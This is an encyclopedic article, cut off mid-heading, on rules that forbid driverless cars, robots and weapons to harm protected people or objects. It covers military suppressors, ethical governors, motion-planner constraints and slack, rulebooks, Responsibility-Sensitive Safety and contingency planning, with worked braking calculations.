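# Rules that forbid autonomous vehicles and robots to harm protected people and objects, and where such rules fail

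## What a protected-object rule is and where the idea came from

A protected-object rule forbids a machine from harming listed kinds of people, animals or objects, but doesn't specify what the machine should do instead. Engineers write such rules into the control software of driverless cars and mobile robots, and military researchers have proposed them for weapons. Ordinary planning software handles everything else, such as the route, the speed and when to change lanes.

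A protected-object rule has four parts, illustrated here by a driverless car travelling at 50 km/h on a city street as a pedestrian steps off the kerb ahead. The protected class is the set of people or objects the rule covers, here pedestrians. The forbidden effect is what must not happen to them, such as a collision or, in a stricter version, a pass closer than one metre. The trigger is the condition that activates the rule, such as the car's planned path crossing the path the pedestrian will probably take. The fallback is what the car does once the rule has blocked its plan. It may brake, stop or steer around the pedestrian. If it is already stationary and its software cannot interpret the scene, it may send a question to a remote-assistance worker, who answers without driving the car. A rule with the right protected class and forbidden effect can still fail if its trigger comes too late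 or its fallback endangers somebody else.

### Forbidding, weighing and rescuing

The same car could spare the pedestrian without any such rule, using a method sketched in *Ethical Decision Making During Automated Vehicle Crashes* (Goodall, 2014). For every path open to the car, the software lists the possible outcomes, multiplies the severity of each by its probability and adds up the products. It then picks the path with the lowest total. Goodall thought it problematic to reduce death, injury and property damage to one number. Even if somebody did so and gave the pedestrian's injury a high severity, avoiding enough harm elsewhere could still outweigh it. A prohibition removes every path that hits her before the software compares the rest.

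Gerdes and Thornton (2016), in *Implementable Ethics for Autonomous Vehicles*, compare two ways to design a car to avoid collisions. A designer could penalize a collision a thousand or a million times more heavily than a sharp turn of the wheel, or could require the car to avoid the collision however abrupt the steering has to be. Gerdes and Thornton think the requirement makes more sense. The two designs would usually behave the same, since a car can nearly always drive smoothly, obey the law and hit no one.

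*Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) offers a hypothetical in which automation halves total road deaths while pedestrian deaths double. Judged only by total deaths, that is a success. *Testing autonomous vehicles and AI* (2024) summarises a report for the European Commission under which the deployment would be unethical, because it raises the risk to one group of road users. This standard is also a prohibition, but it applies to a fleet's record rather than a single manoeuvre, so a fleet could meet it even if one of its cars ran somebody over. The main reason *Testing autonomous vehicles and AI* gives for wanting some weighing of outcomes is that nobody can write an explicit rule for every mixture of weather, road and traffic. It describes "ethical goal functions" that would guide a car when breaking a road rule is the better course.

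Forbidding harm is also different from requiring rescue. The usual reference point is Isaac Asimov's First Law of Robotics, from the 1942 story "Runaround", which contains both duties: a robot "may not injure a human being or, through inaction ...". A robot can satisfy the first duty by standing still in an empty room. The second is far more demanding, since it would require a parked driverless car that detected a lorry about to hit a cyclist to pull out and take the impact itself.

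Goodall points out that Asimov wrote the laws as a literary device to show how such a system fails. Read literally, the First Law would prohibit sudden braking even to avoid a crash, because braking can give the passengers whiplash. A car that followed it might never leave the driveway, since entering traffic carries some risk of injuring someone. Gerdes and Thornton therefore drop the inaction clause and the word "harm", and instead give the car a duty not to initiate a collision. A car can work out how to avoid a collision from where things are, whereas avoiding harm would require it to compute who will be hurt and how badly. Under their version, the car need not sacrifice itself to intervene in an accident that would not otherwise involve it, and the humans involved remain responsible if a hand is caught in a closing door. They accept that the result will sometimes be worse overall, for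 example when a car causes heavy property damage to spare a pedestrian a minor injury. From the duty not to initiate a collision they derive three ranked rules, with pedestrians and cyclists given the highest priority.

### The military proposal

*Artificial Intelligence in Weapons*, by the Australian defence researchers Galliott and Scholz (2018), gives the clearest statement of the approach. It proposes "minimally-just" AI, or MinAI, for weapons that humans aim. People choose the target, and the weapon receives the target data from outside. Its own sensor then examines the area it is about to strike. If the sensor finds a protected symbol such as a red cross, a protected site such as a hospital, or a sign of surrender, and the planners had not expected it there, the weapon overrides the order and switches to a failsafe. The paper describes this as an elementary suppressor, with a short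 list of constraints that programmers fix in the code so that the machine has little to interpret.

The suppressor applies only to unexpected protective signs. If targeting staff already know about a red cross and have judged it a fake, they can go ahead, and a log records their decision. Galliott and Scholz included this condition because fighters may misuse protective signs. It also means that the suppressor catches mistakes but does not stop a commander who intends to hit a hospital, because that commander already expects the hospital to be there.

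How much that matters depends on why protected people die. *Developing a Trusted Human-AI Network for Humanitarian Benefit* (Devitt, Scholz et al., 2021) reports an analysis of more than 2,000 incidents of civilian casualties. Some followed from a deliberate judgement that the military gain outweighed the harm to civilians. The vast majority came from human error, where soldiers missed signs that civilians were present or mistook civilians for combatants. So for forces that try to obey the law, a device that catches mistakes targets the more common cause of civilian casualties. It would not prevent intentional attacks, such as those by Russia and Syria on medical facilities, which the paper also mentions.

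Galliott and Scholz place "maximally-just" AI, or MaxAI, at the other end of their spectrum. It reasons about what a weapon may, must and must not do. They consider the ethical governor of Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at Georgia Tech, the most advanced prototype. *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (2018), a survey of such systems, describes the governor as a separate module that intercepts commands from the planning software. When a command involves lethal force, the module gathers evidence about the situation in logical form and tests it against a set of prohibitions and a set of obligations. It vetoes any action that violates a prohibition or leaves an obligation unfulfilled.

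Two simulations that Arkin's group ran show that the governor weighs harms as well as applying a list of forbidden targets. In one, a drone identified enemy soldiers at a funeral, and the governor suppressed the attack because a cemetery counted as a cultural site. In the other, an enemy convoy stood between a hospital, an apartment building and a taxi. The governor found that engaging the convoy was both permitted and obligatory, then searched through weapons and release points for the least destructive strike. It rejected any release point that would damage the hospital or the apartment building and chose one that might kill the people in the taxi. A MinAI suppressor would not weigh harms in this way, but it would probably not have saved the taxi either, since a taxi carries none of the protected symbols that Galliott and Scholz list.

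Galliott and Scholz favor the narrow form. They argue that MaxAI, which must settle conflicts between interests, has more ways to introduce a fatal error of its own, and that its decisions are further removed from the humans who designed it. They also raise practical objections. MaxAI may need reasoning abilities that nobody can promise, computers too large or expensive for a disposable weapon, and neural networks that are hard to explain or supervise. They consider building MaxAI supererogatory, meaning possibly good but not morally required. The practical objections have aged less well than the rest because they depend on what AI could do in 2018.

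The argument about error holds up better, if stated carefully. Scholz and Galliott, in *AI in Weapons*, a conference version of the same paper, claim that MinAI "will never take active lethal or non-lethal action" to harm protected persons. The journal version has "will not". Neither wording promises that protected people are safe, though both are easy to misread that way. A suppressor that misses the red cross lets the strike proceed. The design does guarantee that the suppressor cannot start an attack that no human ordered. Devitt and colleagues, who rename the idea "Protective AI", call it a safety net for this reason. The drawback is that a false positive, where the machine reports a protected object that isn't there, leads it to call off a lawful strike.

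Galliott and Scholz warn that operators who rely on MaxAI may lose their skill at making moral decisions. Operators who trust a suppressor to detect hospitals might also check for them less carefully, a risk the paper does not discuss. Another Australian system, Athena AI, leaves more of the work to the operator. *A method for ethical AI in Defence* (2022) describes it as identifying people and objects that may not be targeted and supporting the human who evaluates the target.

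### From weapons to cars

MinAI is a military proposal and sets out no rule for civilian cars. Galliott and Scholz mention road traffic mostly to show what can go wrong with AI. They cite accidents involving autonomous road vehicles, call neural networks risky in open environments such as road systems, and use doctored stop signs to show how someone might hide a protective symbol from a machine. They also list vehicles driven into pedestrians among the harms that AI might prevent. Civilian rules grew largely out of vehicle control and road law. Gerdes and Thornton, who published two years before the MinAI paper, start from optimal control, a branch of mathematics that engineers first developed for steering rockets. In their scheme, a ban on hitting cyclists enters the calculation in the same way as a limit on engine power.

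Arkin's governor led more directly to civilian systems. *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* reports that Shim and Arkin rebuilt it for healthcare in 2017, to monitor conversations between a patient with Parkinson's disease and a caregiver. *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (2015) credits Arkin with the idea of attaching a module to an existing machine to constrain it. It also describes earlier work in which two of its authors constrained an autonomous vehicle's choice of plans. They proved mathematically that the vehicle's software never executes a plan it has identified as unethical unless no ethical plan is available.

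That proof has two gaps, and both are more serious on the road than they appear in theory. One is the case in which no ethical plan exists. A weapon can then abort and still keep its rule, because it harms nobody on its protected list. Aborting may still leave others in danger. The American strike on a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Afghanistan in 2015 was meant to defend troops on the ground, and if the hospital had been a real military target, calling off the strike would have left those troops exposed. A moving car has no equivalent neutral action. If it brakes hard, it may hurt its passengers or be hit by the car behind. Gerdes and Thornton note that if it stops in its lane behind an obstacle, the two together form a larger obstacle for the traffic that follows.

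Standing still does not always prevent a collision either. Goodall imagines an automated car stopped at a red light, with queued vehicles on all sides and a distracted truck driver approaching from behind. Even with perfect sensors and instant reactions, the car could not avoid being hit. Roboticists call this an inevitable collision state, meaning that every possible future path ends in a collision. More generally, a situation is infeasible when no available action satisfies all the constraints, and a designer has to decide beforehand which constraint may be broken. A civilian rule therefore needs a fallback that somebody has checked for the harm it can do, whereas a weapon's rule can often use "abort" as its fallback.

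### What must hold for the rule to work

The other gap in the proof comes from the word "knows". A vehicle can run over a pedestrian without violating the theorem if its software never recognized her as a pedestrian.

The software goes through five steps between the sensor and the brakes. First it detects that something is there, which in a camera image usually means drawing a box around it. It then classifies what it detected, for example as a person, a bicycle or a tent. Next it tracks the person or object over time, which gives its speed and can reveal a change of state. Devitt and colleagues suggest recognising surrender in this way, when a man puts down a gun and raises his hands. The software then predicts where the person or object will go and what would follow from each path the machine might take, with some estimate of how reliable the prediction is. Finally, it plans what the machine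 will do. The prohibition usually operates only at this last step, so an error in any earlier step means the rule is applied to false information.

Recognising a pedestrian early matters as much as recognising her correctly. Suppose the car from the opening example brakes at 7 metres per second squared, a hard stop on a dry road, and starts braking half a second after its software recognises the pedestrian. From 50 km/h, it needs about 21 metres to stop. If the software recognises her at 25 metres, the car stops in time. If it recognises her at 15 metres and the car has no room to swerve, the car hits her at roughly 32 km/h, even though its code absolutely forbids this.

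The sensing condition is the general form of this requirement. The machine must perceive the protected thing, and whatever marks it as protected, while it can still act to keep the rule. *Criticizing Ethics According to Artificial Intelligence* (2024) raises this problem for Arkin's governor. Unarmed soldiers may be taken prisoner but must be protected, while civilians who join the fighting count as combatants, and a machine has to tell these cases apart before any rule about them is useful. Arkin's group had already listed accurate discrimination among its major assumptions. A driverless car has an easier task, since telling a pedestrian from a lamp post does not require judging anyone's conduct, but it too has to get the category right before the rule can apply.

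Some protected things are recognisable only because people have agreed on a sign for them. These also depend on a convention condition: people must show the sign when it applies, leave it off when it does not, and respect it when they see it. Either condition can fail while the other holds. Devitt and colleagues write that hospitals in Afghanistan and Yemen displayed a red crescent, had reported their positions to the military forces, and were on the No Strike List. The hospitals had followed the convention, but forces attacked them in the mistaken belief that they were military targets. A coloured marking may not stand out to a pilot looking through an infrared sensor, and dust, cloud or darkness can hide it from anyone.

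A rule about pedestrians depends almost entirely on sensing, because people on foot carry no agreed sign. A rule about a school bus loading children also depends on an agreed sign, because the driver has to extend the stop arm from the side of the bus and the car has to recognise it.

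## How the prohibition is written into a motion planner

A motion planner is the software that decides where a car will be over the next few seconds. Many times a second, it compares possible paths, chooses one and sends the matching steering and braking commands to the controls. If the planner chooses by optimisation, its designer can express a priority in the cost function, a number that the planner makes as small as it can, or in the constraints, which rule out any path that violates them. A protected-object rule seems to belong among the constraints, because the planner could trade off a cost against other costs. This works unless no path satisfies all the constraints.

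### Costs and constraints

Gerdes and Thornton begin with a car that has nothing to avoid and only needs to follow a path smoothly. Its cost function is

$$J = C_1\sum_{i=1}^{N} e(i)^2 + C_2\sum_{j=1}^{N-1}\left|\delta(j+1)-\delta(j)\right|$$

Here N is the number of future moments the plan covers, e(i) is the gap between the predicted path and the desired path at moment i, and δ(j) is the steering angle at moment j. The first sum grows when the car strays from the desired path, and the second grows when the steering angle changes a lot. The designer picks the weights C₁ and C₂. The larger C₂ is, the more gently the car steers and the further it may stray from the desired path.

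The planner trades the terms in J against each other at rates set by their weights. It would also trade off a third term for hitting a pedestrian, and the enormous weight needed to prevent that causes numerical trouble, as Gerdes and Thornton point out. When some costs are orders of magnitude larger than others, the optimization problem can become poorly conditioned, and the planner may produce rapidly changing or extreme commands. Writing the prohibition as a constraint avoids the need for such a large weight.

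Their three rules, in order of priority, are:

1. Do not collide with a pedestrian or cyclist.
2. Do not collide with another vehicle, unless avoiding it would break rule 1.
3. Do not collide with any other object, unless avoiding it would break rule 1 or rule 2.

Because the rules say "collide" instead of "harm", the car doesn't have to estimate injuries, which its sensors could hardly support. Software that recognises a cyclist may still fail to detect her posture, which way she is facing or whether she is wearing a helmet. The three rules only require the car to classify what it detects, which Gerdes and Thornton thought the sensing technology of 2016 could do, with some mistakes. The narrower wording also avoids a perverse result that Goodall had described, in which a car that minimises injury steers towards the motorcyclist with a helmet because he is more likely to survive.

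Gerdes and Thornton consider a fourth rule, that the car must obey traffic law unless this conflicts with the first three, but they prefer to treat most traffic law as a cost because that is closer to how people drive. Drivers roll through stop signs, exceed the speed limit by a few miles per hour and cross a double yellow line to get round a double-parked vehicle. They act as though breaking these laws is undesirable but not forbidden, and other drivers often expect it of them. Google's early self-driving cars had difficulty at four-way stops because they waited for everybody else to stop properly. Gerdes and Thornton admit that programming a robot to bend the law is unsettling, but they expect the public to resent cars that slow everyone down.

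This division is awkward for traffic laws meant to protect particular people. For example, the traffic law that requires cars to stop for a loading school bus is meant to keep them from hitting children. A planner that treats this law as a cost may break it when doing so lowers the total cost of a trip. A designer who wants the law to be binding has to make it a constraint.

In a simulation by Gerdes and Thornton, a car's behavior depends on whether lane boundaries are treated as hard constraints or weighted penalties. The car is on a two-lane road with a shoulder, and an obstacle blocks its lane. It can brake to a stop, pass on the left through the oncoming lane, or pass on the right over the shoulder. The same constraint against collisions applies throughout. If both lane boundaries are hard constraints, the car stops and stays there, because every way forward crosses one. If crossing a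 boundary adds a penalty instead, the result depends on the weights. In a passing zone, the designer can set a low penalty for crossing the left boundary, and the collision constraint still keeps the car out of the oncoming lane when another vehicle is coming. Where the car cannot see far enough to detect oncoming traffic in time, that penalty stays high and the car uses the shoulder.

A prohibition written into the motion planner restricts only the planner. Every autonomous vehicle that Gerdes and Thornton knew of had an emergency switch that returned control to a human, who could then make maneuvers the planner is forbidden to make. They ask whether a car that predicts an imminent collision should hand over control, and leave the question open.

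### When no path satisfies every constraint

When no path satisfies every constraint, an optimiser returns no path, but a moving car still needs one. The standard remedy is a slack variable, an extra quantity that lets the planner relax a constraint in exchange for a penalty.

Suppose a car must stay at least 1 metre from any pedestrian, and let d(u) be its smallest distance from a pedestrian along path u. As a hard constraint, the rule is d(u) ≥ 1. To make it a soft constraint, the designer changes it to d(u) ≥ 1 − s, where the slack s is zero or more, and adds a penalty of W × s, where W is a weight, to the planner's objective function. A slack of 0.3 permits a distance of 0.7 metres. Because s can be as large as necessary, some path always qualifies, and the planner picks the one with the lowest objective value. Gerdes and Thornton describe the result as a hybrid in which the car follows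 rules until they conflict and then compares these values.

If the penalty is proportional to the slack and the weight W is large enough, the slack normally stays at zero whenever a path without violations exists. Many planners instead penalise the square of the slack, because squares are convenient to optimise, and the car may then break the rule slightly when nothing forces it to. Suppose W is 1,000 and passing 1 centimetre too close would reduce the steering cost by 0.5. The proportional penalty is 1,000 × 0.01, or 10, so the car keeps its distance. The squared penalty is 1,000 × 0.01², or 0.1, so the car passes too close.

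When there are several rules, the designer gives the more important ones larger weights. Gerdes and Thornton propose to enforce their ranking this way, but a weighted sum lets a large enough gain on a lower rule outweigh a loss on a higher one, which a lexicographic order never allows. Suppose the planner assigns a penalty of 1,000 for each metre per second of impact speed with a pedestrian and 100 for each metre per second with a vehicle. It has only two paths left. On path A the car hits a pedestrian at 1 m/s, and on path B it hits a parked car at 12 m/s. Path A has a penalty of 1,000 and path B has 1,200, so the planner selects path A, which violates the ranking. Raising the pedestrian weight to 10,000 makes it select path B. But if the car would hit the pedestrian at only 0.1 m/s, the penalty for path A is 1,000 again, and the planner selects path A despite the higher weight.

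Fixed weights can reproduce the ranking if the designer sets a lower limit on the pedestrian impacts that count and an upper limit on vehicle impacts. If the software ignores pedestrian impacts below 0.1 m/s and no vehicle impact can exceed 40 m/s, a vehicle weight of 100 gives a worst vehicle charge of 4,000, and any pedestrian weight above 40,000 is enough. The weights then differ by a factor of more than 400, which moves the designer back towards the numerical problems that made constraints attractive. *Weight Certificates for Convex Multi-Objective MPC* (2026) is part of a line of mathematical work on when weights can replace a ranking. In model predictive control (MPC), the planner optimises a few seconds ahead, carries out the first step and then starts again.

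A planner can also follow the ranking exactly by solving several problems in a row. It first finds the smallest possible violation of rule 1. Among the paths that achieve this, it finds the smallest violation of rule 2, and it continues down the list, with comfort last. This takes more computation, and the planner has only a fraction of a second to answer. Researchers are still working on both approaches. *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* (2026) uses the ranking itself, while *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks* (2026) sorts slack variables into tiers by priority.

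A designer may not want an exact ranking. Under one, the car hits the parked vehicle at 43 km/h, which could injure the passengers, to avoid touching a pedestrian at 0.4 km/h. Gerdes and Thornton expect such cases to be rare and think society might accept them in return for clear priorities.

### Rulebooks

Three rules are easy to rank, but a driverless taxi has to follow many more, and for many pairs of rules nobody has settled which should take priority. *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) describes how nuTonomy, a driverless-car company owned by the parts maker Aptiv, dealt with this problem.

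In their scheme, a rule is a function r that assigns a number r(x) to every possible course of events x, where zero means full compliance and larger numbers mean worse violations. They choose measures that still favor better behavior after the car has broken the rule. For a speed limit of 45 km/h, a function that returns 1 if the car ever exceeds the limit does not reward slowing down again, whereas one that returns the time spent above the limit does. For collisions with people, they suggest measuring the kinetic energy transferred to human bodies, so that a car that cannot avoid hitting somebody still brakes as hard as it can.

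That measure brings back some of the harm calculation that Gerdes and Thornton had removed. It can also lead the car to make choices that the designer may not have intended. If the energy grows with the square of the impact speed, hitting two people of equal weight at 13 km/h scores 338 (2 × 13²) and hitting one at 20 km/h scores 400 (20²), so the car would hit the two people. Even a single prohibition therefore requires some weighing of harms once the designer has to measure how badly the car broke it.

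A rulebook is a set of such rules with a partial ranking. One rule may stand above another, the two may have equal rank, or the designer may leave their order open. The ranking of rules then produces a ranking of outcomes:

$$x \lesssim y \ \text{ if, for every rule } r \text{ with } r(x)>r(y), \text{ there is a rule } r'>r \text{ with } r'(x)<r'(y)$$

In words, x is at least as good as y if, for every rule on which x does worse, it does better on some more important rule. When the designer ranks all the rules from most to least important, with no ties, this is the lexicographic order. When all the rules have equal rank, the designer may combine them in a weighted sum. *Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks* (2026) treats both the weighted sum and the lexicographic order as special cases of a rulebook.

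Censi and colleagues use no concept of infeasibility because, they write, sometimes every outcome is terrible and the car still has to choose the least terrible one. A rulebook therefore contains no hard constraints in the strict sense. But a rule against hitting people, placed alone at the top, works like one whenever a safe path exists, because any path that obeys the rule ranks above every path that breaks it. When no safe path exists, the planner selects the path that violates the rule least, so the designer does not have to add slack variables afterwards.

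A rulebook can leave the order of some rules open. In one example, a car meets a stationary vehicle in its lane. The car can stop behind it, squeeze past inside the lane with too little clearance, or cross the lane boundary and keep its distance. The rule against getting stuck ranks highest, and the rules on clearance and lane keeping sit below it in no set order. Both ways of passing therefore rank above stopping, but neither ranks above the other. If a developer then ranks clearance above lane keeping, the car crosses the boundary, and with the opposite ranking it squeezes past. Planning results for nuTonomy's research car, a Renault Zoe, matched this behavior.

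Censi and colleagues also prove that a developer can fill in a missing priority, merge rules of equal rank or add a new rule at the very bottom without reversing any strict preference already in the rulebook. Inserting a rule higher up can reverse one. A legislature could therefore set the top priorities, including any rule on protected objects, and manufacturers could complete the rest without weakening them. Censi and colleagues want regulators rather than engineers to set the priorities on safety and liability, after public debate. The only priority they regard as settled is that human safety comes first.

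The theorem covers how the car ranks outcomes, not whether the planner will find the best path or correctly predict where each path leads. The rulebooks in nuTonomy's production code had about 15 rules, for a limited area of operation. Censi and colleagues estimated that covering all the rules in Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, including rarely relevant ones such as not scaring farm animals.

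Two 2026 papers, *Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks* and *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty*, extend the scheme to cases where the outcome of a path is uncertain. *ScenicRules* (2026), a benchmark for driving software, arranges rules in groups whose order can change with the situation. For an ambulance on duty, for instance, progress may rank above staying on the correct side of the road. *ScenicRules* also proposes an algorithm that learns the order by swapping groups until the results match what human annotators prefer. This is sensible for comfort and progress, but if the swaps included the group that protects people, the annotators' preferences could demote it. A designer who intends a prohibition would therefore have to hold that group fixed.

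Statutes are written in words, so a rulebook needs a way to score numerically how well a path complies with each rule. *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (Manas, Keser and Knoll, 2025) surveys attempts to provide one. Many researchers use temporal logic, a notation for statements about what must hold always, eventually or until something else happens. One variant, signal temporal logic, also measures by how much a path meets or misses a rule. If the rule is that the car must always stay 1 metre from pedestrians, a path whose closest pass is 1.4 metres scores +0.4 and one that passes at 0.7 metres scores −0.3. A planner can require a positive score, which makes the rule a hard constraint, or penalize negative scores, which makes it a soft one.

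Researchers have encoded parts of German traffic law in this way, including safe following distances and right of way at junctions. Encoding all of a country's traffic law takes a lot of work, and most projects start with a subset. Manas and colleagues also describe an experimental system in which software retrieves the traffic laws that apply to a scene and a large language model interprets them for the planner. When the car approaches a school bus with flashing lights, the model outputs that the car should stop. This could spare engineers from writing every local rule by hand, but it also makes the prohibition depend on a language model's interpretation of the law, which nobody can inspect in advance as they could inspect a line of code.

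### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

A ranking can also put avoiding blame ahead of reducing damage. Censi and colleagues tested their planner with two simulated vehicles that suddenly appeared about 12 metres ahead, one in each lane, both approaching at 1 m/s. The car was travelling at 9.5 m/s and could brake at no more than 3.5 m/s², so it needed nearly 13 metres to stop. When all collisions counted alike, it swerved into the opposite lane, because the longer path left more room to brake and made the impact slower. When avoiding collisions in which it would be at fault ranked above avoiding others, it stayed in its lane and hit the wrong-way vehicle at a higher impact speed. Censi and colleagues say that this kind of ranking captures the idea of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a model from the driver-assistance company Mobileye.

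Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) proposed RSS in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* because they thought testing alone could never prove a car safe enough. They wanted no more than one death per billion hours of driving. Showing this on the road would take about a billion hours, or thirty billion miles, and testing would have to start again after every change to the planning software. They accepted, as Goodall did, that a car cannot avoid every collision, so they designed RSS to guarantee only that the car will never cause an accident.

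The central formula gives the smallest safe distance between a car and the one ahead of it:

$$d_{\min} = \left[v_r\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}a_{\text{max,accel}}\,\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r+\rho\, a_{\text{max,accel}})^2}{2a_{\text{min,brake}}} - \frac{v_f^2}{2a_{\text{max,brake}}}\right]_+$$

- v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars.
- ρ is the rear car's response time.
- a_max,accel is the most the rear car may accelerate during that time.
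- a_min,brake is the weakest braking the rear car may use afterwards.
- a_max,brake is the hardest braking the rear car expects from the front car.
- The brackets with the plus sign turn a negative result into zero.

The first three terms add up to the distance the rear car covers before it stops, and the last is the distance the front car covers. Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h). The rear car takes 0.5 seconds to respond, accelerates at up to 2 m/s² during that time, and then brakes at 6 m/s² or more, while the front car brakes at 8 m/s² or less. The safe distance is then 22 metres. It would be 47 metres if the rear car had to allow for the front car stopping instantly. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues think regulators should set these values, because they determine both how safe the model is and whether traffic can flow.

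When the gap falls below d_min, the car must make a "proper response". After the response time, it brakes at a rate of at least a_min,brake until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. The proof that the car never hits the one ahead starts from a safe gap and shows that, each time the gap becomes unsafe, the response prevents contact until the gap is safe again. It assumes that the front car does not reverse or brake harder than a_max,brake.

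In RSS, each neighbouring road user sets an upper limit on how fast the car may accelerate, and the car keeps to the lowest limit. These limits cannot conflict, because braking satisfies them all. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues note that the rules could conflict if a car also had to speed up when somebody approached quickly from behind. RSS does require a car to avoid other people's accidents by swerving or braking, but only if the manoeuvre does not break the basic rules and cause another accident.

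*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) checks part of Mobileye's Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) rules with KeYmaera X, a program that verifies proofs about moving systems. It proves the absence of collisions for motion along the lane and compiles the model into Python code for which the proof still holds. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) observes that Mobileye wrote RSS as equations of motion, not in logic, so nobody could derive what its rules jointly permit or require. The paper supplies a logic of obligations for that purpose.

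For pedestrians, RSS uses the same structure with different values and adds rules about priority. On a residential street, the pedestrian has priority. If she is standing still, RSS assumes a response time of half a second and acceleration and braking of 2 m/s², so the car must be able to stay out of a circle around her with a radius of 50 centimetres. At a crossing where the car has a green light, the car has priority and may assume that a pedestrian on the pavement will stay there. If she steps out while the car can still stop, it must stop. If she steps out too late for the car to stop and it hits her, the car is not responsible, even if it was travelling at normal speed.

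A car can comply with RSS and still break a rule against harming protected people or objects. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that no collisions happen if all road users, including pedestrians, follow the model, but the model has no special provision for a four-year-old who does not know what a red light means.

The same gap exists for pedestrians the car cannot see. Under RSS, the car must allow for somebody behind every obstruction, except where that person's behaviour would be unreasonable, and regulators would set the speeds that count as reasonable. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues say the autonomous car can assume that a child behind a parked car will not step out in front of it. They permit this assumption because a car that prepared for the worst behind every obstruction could not merge onto a main road when a building blocks its view.

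### A pedestrian 12 metres ahead

The effect of that assumption shows up in a short calculation. A car drives at 40 km/h, or 11.11 m/s, past a row of parked vans. A pedestrian steps out 12 metres ahead. The car takes 0.5 seconds to recognise her and start braking, brakes at 6 m/s² and has no room to swerve. With the pedestrian as a stationary front car and no acceleration during the delay, the RSS formula becomes

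$$d = v\rho + \frac{v^2}{2a} = 11.11\times 0.5 + \frac{11.11^2}{2\times 6} \approx 15.8 \text{ m}$$

The car needs 15.8 metres to stop but has only 12. It travels 5.6 metres before the brakes act, slows over the remaining 6.4 metres, and hits the pedestrian at 6.8 m/s (about 24 km/h). Hard constraints, slack variables and rulebooks all give this result because, once she has stepped out, every path still open to the car ends in a collision, and the most the rule can do is make the car brake as hard as possible.

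The car could have kept the rule by driving more slowly beforehand. Solving the equation for speed gives

$$v_{\max} = -a\rho + \sqrt{a^2\rho^2 + 2ad}$$

which for 12 metres is 9.4 m/s, just under 34 km/h. The ban on hitting pedestrians has turned into a speed limit that depends on how far ahead a person could appear.

| Distance at which a pedestrian may appear | Highest speed from which the car can stop |
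|---|---|
| 5 m | 19 km/h |
| 8 m | 26 km/h |
| 12 m | 34 km/h |
| 20 m | 46 km/h |
| 30 m | 58 km/h |

These limits assume that she may appear at any moment and reach the car's path at once. A wider gap between the car and the vans relaxes them, because she then needs time to reach the car's path. Assuming that people behind vans will stay there also relaxes them. RSS allows this assumption, and under it the car may pass the vans at 40 km/h. Whether the prohibition protects a hidden pedestrian therefore depends on a value that somebody sets for how people behave, which the rule does not mention.

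### Planning for somebody who may not be there

Driving at 34 km/h past every parked van is safe but slow, and there is usually nobody behind the van. *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviews methods of preparing for events that designers can foresee but whose timing they cannot predict. It divides the methods into reactive ones, which act once the car has detected the event, and proactive ones, which keep a safe response available beforehand.

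A common reactive design leaves the main planner unchanged and adds a filter after it. The filter changes the planner's command as little as it can while keeping the car within a safe region. One version uses a control barrier function, whose value is positive inside the safe region and zero at its edge, and limits how much of this margin the car may use in one step. If the margin is 10 metres and the limit is a fifth, the next step must leave at least 8 metres. The filter resembles the suppressor that Galliott and Scholz proposed for weapons, but it can adjust commands as well as block them. Zheng and colleagues warn that it is hard to construct a valid function for complex traffic. If the function is invalid, the filter may find no permitted command when one is needed, for example when another car cuts in aggressively.

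A filter also cannot help once the car is in an inevitable collision state or, to use the review's broader term, the inevitable failure set. A car travelling at 40 km/h with a pedestrian 12 metres ahead is in that set. The car was at risk of entering the set before she appeared, and only a planner that accounts for people it has not detected could have kept the car out of it.

Proactive planners do this with a tree of possible futures. For the row of vans, a pedestrian steps out in one branch and the road is empty in the other. The car cannot yet tell which is real, so both branches must share a first part, which the review calls a trunk. Along the trunk, the planner slows the car just enough that it can stop if a pedestrian steps out. When the car can see past the van and nobody is there, it follows the second branch and speeds up. The designer can also require every branch to end in a state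 from which the car can stay safe indefinitely, to cover the time after the plan ends.

In Zheng and colleagues' formulation, the safety constraint applies in full on every branch, however improbable, which is this design's most useful feature for a prohibition. The planner may give the pedestrian branch a weight of only 1%, which affects the comfort and travel time it aims for, but it must still avoid hitting her on that branch. In the more general problem that this formulation approximates, however, the designer sets a tolerance for the probability of failure. The branches approximate that problem only as well as they cover what can happen.

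The guarantee therefore covers only the scenarios in the tree. If the designers included a walking adult and a child comes out on a scooter, the car may be going too fast. But if they include every conceivable person and speed, the car may hardly move. Zheng and colleagues mention that worst-case methods can cause this "Frozen Robot Problem". Some recent planners seek a compromise. One that Zheng and colleagues cite, by Nyberg, Gautier and Tumova (2026), calculates everywhere a hidden road user could get to and keeps a braking option available, without driving as though somebody were always there.

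All these methods also take their information from other software. Zheng and colleagues note that studies of safety filters usually assume simplified vehicle motion and an ideal signal that the event has occurred, and that nobody has yet determined how well the guarantees hold under real perception errors. They find that researchers mostly have formal guarantees for physical hazards, such as a vehicle that cuts in, but rely largely on testing when a scene is hard to interpret or unlike the software's training data.

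## Who and what is protected: laws, standards and public surveys

In 2021 Germany became the first country to pass a comprehensive law on driverless cars on public roads. The law includes a rule on what a car must spare when it cannot avoid doing harm. That rule grew out of *Ethics Commission Automated and Connected Driving* (2017), a report that the federal transport ministry (BMVI) commissioned from fourteen people, including lawyers, philosophers, an auxiliary bishop and managers from Daimler and Volkswagen. Udo Di Fabio, a former judge of the Federal Constitutional Court, chaired the group. Four of the report's twenty rules deal directly with whom or what a car must spare.

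### The Ethics Commission's rules

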